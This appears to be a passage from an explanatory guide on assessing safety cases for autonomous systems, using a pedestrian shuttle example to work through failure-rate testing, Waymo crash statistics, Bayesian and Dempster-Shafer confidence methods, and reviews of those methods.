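The claim about the shuttle covers every pedestrian encounter on the route, so the assessor lists the situations that occur there and notes which evidence covers each one. Some gaps become obvious only when she compares the pieces of evidence. The track tests didn't include a child stepping out from behind a van, and the road encounters didn't include busy times at the school, so the company may never have tested, outside simulation, how the shuttle responds to a child running into the road near the school.

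She can estimate how much a gap matters. Suppose one encounter in ten happens after dark, and all 3,000 road encounters were in daylight. Even a shuttle that never failed by day would exceed the claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 if it failed more than once per 1,000 night encounters. Ruling that out with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 night encounters without a failure, and more daylight driving would not help.

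An average rate can also hide a serious failure that affects few people. If wheelchair users account for 1 in 1,000 encounters, the shuttle could fail to yield to almost 1 in 10 of them and still meet the claim. The assessor should therefore ask for separate claims about such groups. Track tests are useful for this because the company can choose which situations to test. About 30 tests with a dummy in a wheelchair, all without a failure, would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10 on the track, and about 300 would rule out 1 in 100.

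### How many clean trials a failure rate needs

The calculation starts from the same formula as the likelihood ratios: with a constant failure rate *p* and independent encounters, the chance of *n* clean ones is (1−*p*)^*n*. To claim a rate below *p* with 95% confidence, the company needs so many clean encounters that a shuttle with a rate of *p* or worse would have at most a 5% chance of achieving them:

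(1−*p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1−*p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p*

For 1 in 10,000 this gives about 29,960 clean encounters. If there is one failure, the calculation has to include the chance of one failure as well as none:

(1−*p*)^*n* + *np*(1−*p*)^(*n*−1) ≤ 0.05

The requirement then rises to about 47,440 encounters. With two failures it is about 62,960.

Here, 95% confidence means that a shuttle too dangerous to meet the claim would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the claim is true. The same method gives an upper bound on the failure rate for each of the shuttle's results.

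| Evidence | Failures counted | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 600 track tests | 0 | About 1 in 200 |
| 603 track tests, including the 3 disputed runs | 3 | About 1 in 78 |
| 3,000 road encounters | 0 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 road encounters | 1 | About 1 in 630 |
| 3,000 road encounters | 2 | About 1 in 480 |
| 30,000 simulated encounters | 0 | About 1 in 10,000 |

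The road encounters are the most direct evidence, but even when interpreted as favorably as possible, they support a claim ten times weaker than the company's. Only the simulations are numerous enough to support a bound of 1 in 10,000. There are just 44 more runs than the minimum needed, which suggests that someone at the company did this calculation. However, the bound is valid only if the simulator reproduces the shuttle's real failures.

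A test that allows no failures can also reject systems that are safe enough. A shuttle that fails in 1 of 20,000 encounters, half the claimed rate, would get through 29,960 encounters without a failure only 22% of the time. A shuttle with a tenth of the claimed rate would do so 74% of the time. A company that expects its system to be only slightly better than the threshold should plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

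### Adding the shuttle's results together

Adding up the company's 600 track tests, 3,000 road encounters and 30,000 simulations assumes that the shuttle has the same failure rate in all three settings. With no failures, the total of 33,600 would put the upper bound on that rate at about 1 in 11,200, which would appear slightly better than the claim requires. But if the shuttle fails once in 1,000 encounters on the road and on the track and never in the simulator, the 30,000 simulations provide no evidence about its failure rate on the road.

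Adding simulation results can also make road failures look rarer. If both interventions count as failures, the road encounters alone give a bound of 1 in 480. Including the simulations gives two failures in 33,600 and a bound of 1 in 5,300, about one-eleventh as high, even though nobody has learned more about the road.

Adding results together is reasonable when they come from the same software under the same mix of conditions, such as two months of driving on the same route. Otherwise the assessor should keep a separate bound for each setting.

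### Stopping rules and software changes

The figure of 29,960 applies only if the company fixed the test's length in advance. Suppose the company plans that number, sees one failure and extends the test to 47,440. It then sees another failure, extends the test to 62,960 and stops there because the result meets the formula for two failures. Although each calculation is correct on its own, a shuttle with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 now has three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 9%. The plan should either fix the length or set stricter thresholds for each point at which the company may stop.

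Restarting the count after every failure and reporting only the last failure-free streak is more misleading. A shuttle that fails in exactly 1 in 10,000 encounters would eventually produce a failure-free streak of 29,960, after about 190,000 encounters on average.

The company may fairly reply that it had to restart because it fixed a fault after each failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires testing that supports a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. If only 1,000 of the shuttle's 3,000 road encounters used the current version, those 1,000 give a bound of about 1 in 330. But a company that tries enough versions will eventually have one that passes by luck, so the safety case should report how many versions the company tested and how each one failed.

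Developers would like credit for steady improvement. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied eight models of reliability growth to 51 months of data from the robotaxi company Waymo, which included 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over. After correcting the models for past errors, they estimated the median distance to the next disengagement at about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

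They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a safety-critical system is safe enough. The latest software change might greatly increase the failure rate, and the model would not reflect this until the next failure. They also warn that measuring safety by disengagements gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements instead of danger. For example, the shuttle's figures would improve if its safety driver hesitated to intervene.

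### Fatal crashes and the 275 million miles

The best-known statement of the problem is a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. As Zhao and colleagues recount, the RAND study found that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. This figure comes from the same formula as for the shuttle, 3 divided by *p*, but with a much smaller *p*. Showing a rate 20% lower than human drivers' would take about 5 billion miles.

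Aircraft have an even stricter target of one failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, note that demonstrating this rate would take about 115,000 years of testing. Even with 1,000 copies of the system running continuously, it would take more than a century.

### What driverless mileage supports in 2026

Waymo's fleet has now driven almost as far as the RAND figure. On 24 September 2026, Waymo announced results for all its driving without a human driver up to the end of June, a total of 271.3 million miles according to its safety website. It compares its crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in five metropolitan areas, regardless of fault.

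- Crashes with a serious or fatal injury were 95% lower, or 55 fewer than expected. The published rates imply about 3 such crashes, against about 58 at the human rate.
- Crashes with any reported injury were 82% lower, or 841 fewer.
- There were 7 crashes with an injured pedestrian, against about 93 expected.

The result for serious injuries is robust even though it is based on only 3 crashes. The method used for the shuttle gives an upper bound of about 0.029 serious-injury crashes per million miles, 86% below the human benchmark of 0.21. The mileage therefore supports the claim that this fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average of all human-driven vehicles in the same areas.

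The figure of 841 is less well supported. Waymo says that "at least 841 people" avoided injury, but "at least" is wrong because the number depends on an estimate that police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the difference would be about 510 crashes and the reduction about 74%, which is still a large benefit.

Other sources help to rule out errors in the police data. Insurance claims, for example, don't depend on whether anyone called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison covering 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for the overall driving population and 90% lower than for drivers of recent vehicles with modern safety features. However, these claims concern the same fleet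 as the police data, and Waymo collaborated on the study. Waymo also wrote the crash reports that outside reviewers rely on. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 of the more serious crashes and found that in 48, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

The mileage is not yet enough to answer the question about deaths. At the 2013 human rate, a fleet would have about three fatalities in 271 million miles, and a single fatality would raise the RAND requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them as a separate category. It also advises against comparing its record with a national average, because crash rates vary greatly by place.

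Several other claims lack support:

- *The current software is this safe.* The comparison pools all software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each.
- *The fleet is this safe elsewhere.* The results exclude freeways and contain almost no snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the vehicles use only pre-mapped urban roads.
- *The fleet is safer than a sober, attentive driver.* Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them.

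Waymo itself says that the comparison does not establish whether its vehicles are "safe enough", and leaves that to its safety case.

One crash in October 2025 shows how a large record can miss a type of harm. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that took a wrong turn onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV tried to drive around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison leaves out this crash because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. The contact rule is fair, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact. But it means the 271 million miles provide little evidence about crashes that a stopped Waymo causes between other vehicles.

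Comparing crash types by their share of the total can also mislead. Rear-end crashes made up about a sixth of injury crashes for human drivers and nearly half for Waymo, even though Waymo's rate of them was 48% lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that when the rate of one crash type falls by more than the total, other types can make up a larger share even as they become rarer.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

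The calculations so far assume the assessor knows nothing about the system before the test. She usually knows something, and Bayesian inference lets her use it. She starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Few people can justify a complete prior, though. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a more realistic example, an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

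Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief of this kind. Many priors are consistent with it, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the shuttle's failure rate is at most 1 in a million. If the road test produces no failures, the worst case puts that 90% at exactly 1 in a million. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, because a shuttle that barely misses the claim is the kind of unsafe shuttle most likely to have a clean record. With prior confidence *θ* that the rate is at most *ε*, her confidence after *n* clean encounters that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least:

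*θ*(1−*ε*)^*n* ÷ [*θ*(1−*ε*)^*n* + (1−*θ*)(1−*p*)^*n*]

The next table gives the number of clean encounters she needs to become 95% confident in the shuttle's claim.

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in a million | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 51,900 |
| 50% | About 29,700 |
| 80% | About 15,700 |
| 90% | About 7,550 |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatal crashes. With 90% prior confidence that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers, it takes 69 million miles without a fatality, instead of 275 million, to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as they are. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million.

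In the last row of the table, an assessor with 95% prior confidence needs no road tests, because she has assumed what the tests were supposed to show. Her argument then depends entirely on how she justified her prior, and she should write that justification down before seeing the results. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that can stop the vehicle without machine learning, since engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They say nobody has yet worked out how to justify a prior strong enough for the safety people want from driverless vehicles. The shuttle's brake certificate would not justify a prior confidence of 90%.

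A single failure can also overturn a strong prior. After 3,000 clean road encounters, the assessor who started at 90% would be about 92% confident in the claim. If one intervention counted as a failure, her confidence would drop below 7%. A shuttle with a failure rate of 1 in a million would have only a 0.3% chance of failing even once in 3,000 encounters, so one failure is strong evidence that her prior was wrong.

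The detail in the log matters too. If an entry records only "intervention", the assessor can't tell whether the shuttle ignored a pedestrian or braked for a shadow. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that data that omit the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

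If she also doubts that the trials are independent, a longer failure-free record may not help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that such doubt eventually undermines confidence in the claim if no failures occur, but that confidence can continue to grow if some do. This can happen because a very long failure-free record may mean only that each trial repeats the one before, and scattered failures are evidence against that.

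### Two lines of evidence for one claim

A multi-legged argument supports one claim with two or more separate lines of evidence, or "legs". The shuttle company might combine road tests with a mathematical analysis of the software, hoping the analysis would catch what the tests missed. Whether the second leg strengthens the argument depends on what the two have in common.

In 2007, Bev Littlewood and David Wright used a probability model of an idealised safety system to study an argument with two legs, statistical testing and verification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they also found cases in which adding an entirely favourable second leg reduced confidence in the claim.

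An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 2,000 shuttles, half meet the claim (the good shuttles) and half don't (the bad ones). Each company writes a definition of "pedestrian in the path" and uses it for both its tests and its analysis. For one in ten of the good shuttles and one in ten of the bad, the definition is so narrow that the shuttle always passes both. With a sound definition, a good shuttle passes the tests 90% of the time but the analysis only 50% of the time, because the analysis is strict and often inconclusive. A bad shuttle with a sound definition passes each one 5% of the time.

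| Result | Shuttles that meet the claim | Shuttles that don't | Share that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Passed the tests | 910 | 145 | 86% |
| Passed the analysis | 550 | 145 | 79% |
| Passed both | 505 | 102 | 83% |

Passing either the tests or the analysis is good evidence, but passing both is weaker evidence than passing the tests alone. A good shuttle with a sound definition often fails the strict analysis, so a shuttle that passes both is more likely to have a definition so narrow that no shuttle could fail. If a different team wrote the definition for the analysis, with its own one-in-ten chance of being too narrow, the share of good shuttles among those that pass both would rise to 96%.

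Littlewood and Wright took no position on how often real cases have this problem. It isn't a reason to avoid second legs, since the same two results that would otherwise lower confidence can raise it greatly when the legs are independent. The assessor should ask what single mistake would make both legs look good. For the shuttle, candidates include the definition of a pedestrian, the labelling tool and the engineer who decides which runs count. Using separate teams doesn't guarantee diversity, because two teams trained in the same way may independently make the same mistake.

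### When the required quantity is out of reach

The assessor should first check whether the missing evidence can be collected. The shuttle company needs about 26,960 more clean road encounters if neither intervention counts and the software has not changed. If each shuttle meets 100 pedestrians a day, six shuttles would need about 45 days to collect them. The company may find it inconvenient to freeze its software for that long, but that is a poor reason to accept weaker evidence. Safety drivers would protect pedestrians in the meantime.

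For much rarer failures, the company can start with a small service and extend it as evidence accumulates. Rushby's *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017) uses this approach to explain how regulators can certify an aircraft type after perhaps 1,000 test flights when the whole fleet may make 100 million or more. On the first day, regulators need confidence only in the first six months and the few aircraft then in service, not in the type's entire lifetime. Experience from those months supports the next, larger step.

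The size of each step depends on prior confidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for *n* hours without failure has only about a 50% chance of surviving another *n* if nothing else is known. If there was already 95% confidence that it had no critical faults, they expect it to run for about 10*n* more. They are describing conventional systems, whose developers can argue that the software is free of critical faults. Nobody can plausibly argue that about a neural network that detects pedestrians, so the shuttle's steps should be smaller. Collecting evidence this way also raises an ethical problem, because the people on the route bear the risk while the company gathers its data. The town should set the number of shuttles and the conditions for stopping before the first one runs without a safety driver.

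Another option is to add a second safeguard, such as an emergency brake with its own radar. If the road evidence supports a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the main system, the brake has to prevent at least nine out of ten of the main system's failures to bring the combined rate down to 1 in 10,000. About 30 trials without a failure would support this at 95% confidence, but only if they represent the situations in which the main system fails. Ordinary trials could miss situations that may defeat both systems, such as a child hidden by a van. The two 95% results also guarantee only 90% confidence in the combined claim, a problem discussed in "Judging the case as a whole".

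The company can also change how the shuttle is used so that it needs less evidence. A higher failure rate might be tolerable if the shuttle ran at walking pace or stopped at every crossing, because its failures would do less harm. The town has to decide what rate is tolerable, and it should base that decision on the harm, not on how many tests the company has finished.

If none of this is possible, the assessor should report the rate that the evidence supports. For the shuttle, that is 1 in 1,000 if replays rule out both interventions as failures and 1 in 480 if they rule out neither. The company has to supply the missing evidence for 1 in 10,000 before it removes the safety drivers, although not having shown that rate does not mean that the shuttle is dangerous.

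## Judging the case as a whole

After judging each item of evidence, an assessor still has to judge the whole case, because good evidence can leave the top claim unproven if the argument omits a necessary claim. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore assess the logic first and then the objections, and they calculate a level of confidence only if the argument passes both checks. This order is sensible because the calculation combines only the claims stated in the argument and cannot reveal that one is missing.

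### Whether the subclaims entail the claim above them

Suppose the shuttle company supports its claim about pedestrians with four narrower ones: the shuttle detects the pedestrian, its software decides to brake in time, the controller applies the brakes, and the shuttle then stops before reaching the pedestrian. Even if the company shows that each stage fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, the top claim could still be false, because failures at the four stages could add up to nearly 4 in 10,000. The company needs limits that add up to 1 in 10,000, such as 1 in 40,000 for each stage, and therefore much more evidence.

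The four subclaims also leave out one way of failing to yield. A shuttle waiting at a stop may set off while somebody is crossing in front of it, and evidence about braking doesn't address that. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to add a "side-claim" to a step, stating the conditions under which its subclaims are enough. Here the side-claim would be that the four stages include every way of failing to yield. For an argument over a list of hazards, it would be that the list is complete and that the argument deals with the hazards both individually and in combination.

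Together, the subclaims and the side-claim must entail the claim above them, so that it cannot be false if they are all true. This moves the uncertainty of an inductive safety argument into the premises, where an assessor can question it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if subclaims merely suggest the claim above them, either the reasoning is fallacious or a subclaim is missing.

Critics named this approach "natural language deductivism" to make the point that it does not represent how people argue informally. A more practical worry is that an author can make any step deductive by adding the side-claim "these subclaims are enough". The assessor then has to look at what supports the side-claim. If the only support is an expert's assurance, the step is no stronger than before.

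### Doubts that remain

By the final assessment, someone should have refuted each known defeater, changed the shuttle or the argument so that the defeater no longer applies, or accepted it as a residual doubt. An open defeater leaves the claim above it unsupported, though not necessarily false.

Accepting a doubt also needs justification. Bloomfield and Rushby consider how likely it is that somebody has wrongly dismissed the doubt as unimportant, and what the worst consequence would be. If this risk is above the threshold for concern, the doubt is "significant" and cannot stay in the case. Each "minor" doubt is below the threshold, but several together might exceed it. For example, it might be acceptable for an automatic code checker to leave 10 questions for people to settle, but not 100. Minor doubts are "manageable" if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold. "Negligible"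 doubts would not matter even in large numbers.

| Doubt about the shuttle | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested, outside simulation, a child stepping out from behind a van | Significant | It could happen on any school day, and the child could die |
| The company lost the recordings of 5 ordinary road encounters | Minor and manageable | A collision would have left other traces, but 500 lost recordings would need an explanation |
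| Some track reports give the air pressure in the wrong unit | Negligible | Air pressure hardly affects whether the shuttle stops |

The developer has an interest in choosing a low class for each doubt. The Nimrod project team, for example, graded the fire hazard "tolerable" before a fire destroyed one of the aircraft. The assessor should therefore classify each doubt herself before she looks at the developer's classification.

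### Indefeasibility and whether anyone can show it

Bloomfield and Rushby's demanding standard for dealing with doubts is called "indefeasibility", a term from the philosophy of knowledge. A case meets it when no credible new information would change the decision. Authors and assessors can also use the standard to judge when they may stop.

The main difficulty with indefeasibility is that nobody can show that a case meets it, because it concerns information that nobody has yet. Many people involved with the Nimrod, who thought it was "safe anyway", might sincerely have said in 2005 that nothing credible would change their minds. The people whose judgement is in question also decide what is credible. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that fallible humans cannot know their premises are true and can only try to establish indefeasible belief in them.

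The standard is still useful because a single serious doubt can show that a case fails it. The assessor can also estimate how many doubts remain unfound, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two reviewers search separately. One finds 8 serious doubts and the other finds 6, including 4 of the first reviewer's 8. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's doubts, so if she also found about half of all the doubts, the total is about 12. The two have found 10 between them, so about 2 remain. The true number is probably higher, because some doubts are hard for everyone to find. An assessor in this position should keep searching. If later searches find nothing, she can report who searched and for how long, which is more informative than saying that the case is indefeasible.

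### Ten claims at 95%

A logical assessment treats a claim the assessor is almost sure of the same as one she only just accepts. Numbers can express the difference. Suppose the top claim depends on ten subclaims all being true, and she is 95% confident in each. If they are independent, her confidence in all ten should be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

If she doesn't know how the subclaims are related, the guaranteed minimum for her confidence that all ten are true is 50%. She has a 5% doubt about each, and in the worst case no two are ever false together, so the doubts add up to 50%. In the best case, all ten are true or false together and her confidence stays at 95%. Adding the doubts for two results at 95% likewise gives a guaranteed minimum of 90% for the pair. To guarantee 95% for all ten together, she would need 99.5% for each.

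Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended multiplying the confidences or adding the doubts throughout a case. Both methods ignore the reasons for having several subclaims, and oddly, deleting part of the argument raises the calculated confidence in the rest. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they therefore choose the calculation according to how the subclaims support the claim above. The following table uses their example of three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

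| How the subclaims support the claim above | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their relationship is unknown | Add the doubts and subtract from 100% | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply 90% by the confidence in each later claim given the earlier ones (89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
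| Each covers a separate share of the concerns (50%, 30% and 20%) | Take the weighted average | 86.5% |
| Each addresses the whole claim, and they overlap completely | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole claim, and the doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

The same three inputs give results from 55% to 99.7%, so the choice of calculation can matter more than the inputs. A company that wanted a high figure would describe its pieces of evidence as independent, each supporting the whole claim, although one mistaken definition or faulty tool may affect them all. The assessor should also try the calculations in the more pessimistic rows. If her decision would change, she needs to find out how the claims are related.

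The weighted average can overstate confidence in the top claim. In another of their examples, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30% and everything else for 10%, and confidence in the corresponding subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The average is 90.5%, which is a fair measure of how much of the risk the argument has dealt with. But if the top claim requires all three subclaims to be true, confidence in it cannot exceed 80%, the lowest of the three, and may be as low as 65%.

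### A Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which nodes stand for uncertain statements and arrows show which statements depend on which. Each node has a table of probabilities. These networks are useful when several claims could be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose all ten subclaims use measurements from the shuttle's data recorder, and the assessor is 90% confident that the recorder is accurate. If it is, each subclaim has a 99% chance of being true. If not, each has a 59% chance. The probability of any one subclaim is still 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59, or 95%. If the recorder is the only thing they have in common, the probability that all ten are true is:

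0.9 × 0.99^10 + 0.1 × 0.59^10 ≈ 0.81

This is much higher than the 60% for independent claims, because the errors tend to occur together. But if one subclaim turns out to be false, the probability that the recorder is inaccurate rises from 10% to 82%, and confidence in each of the other nine subclaims falls from 95% to 66%. An assessor who had assumed independence would have rejected the false subclaim and left her confidence in the others unchanged.

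The weak point is the source of the numbers, since nobody has measured the 59%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilities in their own network were "plucked from the air", and they value such networks mainly for trying out different assumptions. Their software testing example suggested that the weak point was the test oracle, which the original argument had assumed to be correct. They also point out that software cannot derive a useful network from the argument diagram alone, because the diagram does not record such dependencies, so somebody who understands the system has to draw the network's arrows.

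### Dempster–Shafer theory

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave part of her belief uncommitted. Ayoub and colleagues use it to combine their scores for sufficiency and insufficiency. In their example, a fault tree analysis (a study of which combinations of faults could cause a failure) scores 0.7 for sufficient, 0.1 for insufficient and 0.2 for uncertain. A set of tests scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

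To combine the two, the assessor multiplies each score for the analysis by each score for the tests. The products that pair "sufficient" with "insufficient" are contradictions, which the rule discards. They sum to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19. The products that favour sufficiency sum to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. She divides this by the remaining 0.81, which gives 0.815 for sufficiency. The same procedure gives 0.111 for insufficiency and 0.074 for uncertainty.

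Discarding contradictions can mislead when there are many of them. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, added operating records showing that the hazard occurred far more often than the claim allowed. They scored these records 0.05 for sufficient, 0.90 for insufficient and 0.05 for uncertain. The combined scores are 0.326, 0.660 and 0.014, so almost no uncertainty remains even though the rule discarded 74% of the total as contradiction. An assessor who saw only the final scores would not know that her sources strongly disagreed.

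### The NASA review of confidence calculations

In their review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 techniques described in 15 papers. Five of the techniques used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced the original worked example, changed some of its inputs and looked for results that nobody could reasonably believe. They found such results for nine techniques. They could not test the other three, because the papers on two of them had no worked example that they could reproduce and the example for the third was unsuitable, so none of the 12 techniques passed.

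Six techniques can give a high score to a case with a serious gap if the rest of its evidence is good. In a version of Ayoub and colleagues' example with 21 hazards, the top claim scored 0.801 for sufficiency. Adding operating records that contradicted the claim about one hazard lowered the score only to 0.777. In another version, the proof that engineers had eliminated one hazard was worthless because somebody had entered its premises incorrectly, but the top claim still scored 0.765.

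Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the hazards into one without changing the system or what was known about it. They report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, which made the argument unacceptable. However, their formula gives 0.555, and they appear to have divided by 21 hazards instead of 3. The corrected figure still shows that the score depends on how someone happens to divide up the hazards, but it is weaker support for their statement that the argument changes from acceptable to unacceptable.

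Other results were just as implausible. In one technique based on Bayesian networks, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. With Nair and colleagues' questionnaire, a hazard log compiled by one incompetent engineer and checked by another could earn a very high score, because one question was about whether there was information on their competence, not whether they were competent.

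The papers contained little evidence that the techniques work. In the only experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and the researchers compared their answers with those of Cyra and Górski's technique. On a five-step scale, the two typically differed by 0.66 to 1.10 steps, depending on the type of argument. When students judged the same argument twice, their two answers differed by about as much. This is encouraging, but the researchers used the same experiment to set the technique's parameters, and the students may have been wrong.

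Graydon and Holloway concluded that there is "no plausible justification" for relying on one of these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy. They did not claim that the underlying probability theory is wrong. They suggested testing whether different analysts get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

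### When numbers help

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in 2025 that most of the implausible results arise because the techniques are meant to assess soundness and strength at the same time. In their method, an assessor would reject a worthless proof or an incomplete hazard list on logical grounds, without calculating confidence. They also multiply confidence in the combined subclaims by confidence in the side-claim. If the first is 90% and confidence that the hazard list is complete is 85%, confidence in the top claim is 76.5%. If confidence in the list were only 0.1%, confidence in the top claim would be close to zero.

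This answer works well for extreme cases but less well for moderate ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their calculations are not particularly sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. With 19 equally weighted subclaims at 95% and one at 70%, the average is still 93.75%. It remains a matter of opinion whether an assessor who is 70% sure of a claim should judge it true, and the calculation is allowed only if they do.

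Bloomfield and Rushby also disagree with Graydon and Holloway about dividing claims. Two equally weighted subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller ones, also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because each smaller claim would have less evidence and deserve less confidence. A simpler safeguard is to fix the original claim's weight before dividing it, so that the ten smaller claims share half the total weight and the average stays at 72.5%.

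The reply includes no experiment, so it does not provide the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. But Bloomfield and Rushby would use numbers more modestly, to compare two arguments, to see where more evidence would be worth its cost, and to justify lighter evidence for less critical systems. They would always use them alongside the logical assessment and the search for defeaters.

Avoiding numbers has dangers too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

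One calculation they recommend is directly useful to someone deciding about the shuttle, because it includes the possibility that the case is wrong:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the case is right + (1 − confidence) × risk if the case is wrong

Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and thinks the rate would be 1 in 500 if the case were wrong. The overall rate is then 0.95 ÷ 10,000 + 0.05 ÷ 500, or about 1 in 5,100. The 5% doubt almost doubles the expected number of failures. The figure of 1 in 500 is a guess, but she can vary it and see whether the decision changes.

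### Grades and Waymo's credibility assessment

Many organisations prefer grades to probabilities. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach for driverless vehicles that builds towards what Waymo calls a Case Credibility Assessment. Assessors grade each claim for "procedural support" (whether the organisation has formally specified the relevant process) and "implementation support" (whether it has shown that it applied the process). They assess the status of each item of evidence separately.

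For the shuttle, a written method for replaying interventions would be procedural support, and records that engineers used it on both interventions would be implementation support. Grading the two separately distinguishes a company that has no method from one that ignores its method, which matters because they need different remedies. But high grades, like other process evidence, do not show that the claim about pedestrians is true.

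Schnelle and colleagues intend the results mainly for internal decisions about improvement, and they do not consider the approach conclusive on its own. Grades suit internal use because a manager who sees a low one can act on it. (The section "How vehicles, railways and medical systems are judged" covers Waymo's outside audit.)

An average grade can hide a fatal gap in a safety case, just as an average probability can. If nine claims score 4 out of 4 and the tenth, that the shuttle detects pedestrians, scores 0, the average is still 3.6, or 90% of the maximum. Using the lowest grade instead avoids this, but then a poor grade for something minor, such as the format of training records, could block a good case.

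A better rule is to decide before grading which claims are critical. A claim is critical if somebody could die if it alone were false. Each critical claim then has to reach a minimum grade, whatever the others score. The average is still useful for checking whether a case is improving from month to month, as long as nobody uses it to decide on acceptance.

### What practitioners think of numbers

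People who work with safety cases seem to share Graydon and Holloway's doubts. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) found scepticism among practitioners that nuanced assessments can be "reduced to a number", and doubts that quantitative methods give trustworthy results. Bloomfield and Rushby add that few participants in this and similar studies showed much enthusiasm for such methods. These opinions don't show that unaided judgement is more accurate.

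The process of estimating may be more useful than the estimate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which two team members weighed the evidence by asking whether they would expect it more if a claim were true than if it were false. They found that this forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were "not directly useful". Their experience comes from only one case, but it is consistent with Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to use numbers to explore an argument.

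### What software can check

Software can do some of the logical assessment. Clarissa/ASCE, the tool that supports Bloomfield and Rushby's method, checks that an argument has a single top claim and that each branch ends in evidence, an assumption or an accepted doubt. It also traces which claims an open defeater leaves unsupported. It does not interpret the claims, so a connected argument would pass even if its steps made no sense.

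Bloomfield and Rushby have taken part in experiments in which large language models such as ChatGPT translate claims into a standard form that names an object, a property and an environment. Other software can then analyse the meaning of the claims. For the shuttle, this could reveal that a claim about the whole route depends on a test result from a dry track. The translation needs checking, because a model that filled in "the route" where the author had named no environment would hide the gap.

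A language model could also review the argument directly and list possible flaws. Before relying on one, the assessor should test it on safety cases with planted flaws, and count its false alarms as well as the flaws it finds. Suppose a case has 200 steps, of which 10 are flawed, and the model flags 8 of the flawed steps and 38 of the 190 sound ones. Only about one in six of the 46 flagged steps has a real flaw. That could still save time, because the assessor would find 8 flaws by checking fewer than a quarter of the steps. But two flaws would remain among the steps the model did not flag, so she could not treat those steps as approved.

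### A verdict on the shuttle

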